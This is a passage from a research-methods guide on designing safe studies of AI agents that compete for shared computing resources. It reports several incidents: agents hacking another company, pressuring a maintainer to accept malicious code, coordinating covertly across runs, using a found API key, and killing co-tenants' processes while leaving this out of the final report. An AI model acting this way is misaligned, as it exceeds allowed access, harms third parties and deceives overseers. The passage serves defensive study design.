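Safety measures take time and money, so they belong in the design and the budget from the start. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how, during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, one group of agents broke into another company and a model in a separate evaluation pressed an outside software maintainer to accept malicious code. Those evaluations tested hacking, and a translation task gives agents much less reason to attack anyone, but an agent that can't get a place on one server still has a reason to look for another.

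Poor isolation can also spoil the data. Anderson reports that agents in one of these evaluations used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. In the other, agents left messages in a shared internal package manager and eventually rebuilt the message board after the company unknowingly cleared it. If groups in a contention study could pass information this way, a later group might start with an earlier group's retry script, and the sixteen groups would no longer be independent. Each group therefore needs new machines, new accounts and its own copy of any package store. Deleting the old machines also ends any scripts still running on them. The agents should be able to reach only the addresses their task requires.

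Spending limits have to be enforced somewhere the agents can't change them. RSI Arena kept the API keys and the software that ran the agents on a separate management machine. Huang and colleagues mention that in an earlier benchmark, PostTrainBench, some agents found an API key and used it to generate training data.

Qian's program checked its spending against a $160 limit before every call and would have stopped on reaching it. This check is not enough when many agents call at once. Suppose the limit is $50, the group has spent $49.90, and twelve agents each check the total before any of them makes a 10-cent call. All twelve pass, and spending reaches $51.10. The program should instead reserve each call's maximum possible cost before sending it, then release whatever the call doesn't use.

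Safety limits can also change the behaviour under study, as a cap on queue places does. Emergency limits should therefore be well above what the agents could plausibly need, so that they don't influence behaviour before they end a run. The researcher should write down the stopping rules in advance. For example, a run might end when an agent contacts an address outside the approved list, when spending reaches the limit, or when an outsider's work slows by more than an agreed amount. Stopped groups should stay in the results, because dropping them would make the agents look calmer than they were.

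Co-tenants, the other people whose programs run on the same machine, need the most protection. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that needed a GPU on which two training jobs were already running. It first called them "stale GPU allocations" and later recognized them as training jobs. It tried to reset the GPU, sent commands meant to end every Python program on the machine, and then shut down six processes by ID. It mentioned none of this in its final report. The two jobs were part of the test, but on a shared machine the same commands would have ended any Python program the agent had permission to stop.

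Telling agents to leave other people's work alone therefore does not protect it well enough. The agents' accounts should not have permission to stop anyone else's programs, and the safest host is one that nobody else uses. If a study needs competing programs whose interruption would destroy useful work, the researcher can run their own and back up the results.

### Choosing a level

A described game is enough for questions about choices the researcher can list in advance, but a sandbox is necessary when the answer could depend on moves, faults or timing that nobody wrote into the game. Live observation means recording what agents already do on a service in ordinary use, without adding agents to create a shortage. It suits questions about how common a problem is and puts outsiders at less risk than a live experiment would. It can rarely show what caused a problem, because the researcher doesn't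 assign agents to different conditions.

| Question | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Do identical agents crowd onto the same server? | Described game | The researcher can list the choices and calculate the best joint plan |
| Do agents act on late or incomplete reports? | Described game | Every group can start from the same history |
| Which wording or feedback reduces crowding? | Described game, then a sandbox for the best few | Many versions are cheap to compare, but the best one may fail in clock time |
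| Do agents write scripts that flood a queue? | Sandbox | Agents need a command line and a running clock |
| Do agents hoard a resource that nobody meters? | Sandbox | A designer who hasn't noticed the resource can't put it in a game |
| Do agents shut down or deceive their rivals? | Sandbox with no outside users | Agents need the ability to do harm, and nobody else should bear it |
| Does a real limit itself change behaviour? | Described game and sandbox, matched | The answer is the difference between them |
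| Do agents hold back when a person is waiting? | Sandbox with volunteers | The people in the queue should know about the experiment |
| How much load do agents put on a service that people use? | Live observation | The answer depends on how many people use agents, and for what |
| How often do agents' conflicts harm other users? | Live observation | A test designed to provoke conflict can't show how often it happens in ordinary use |
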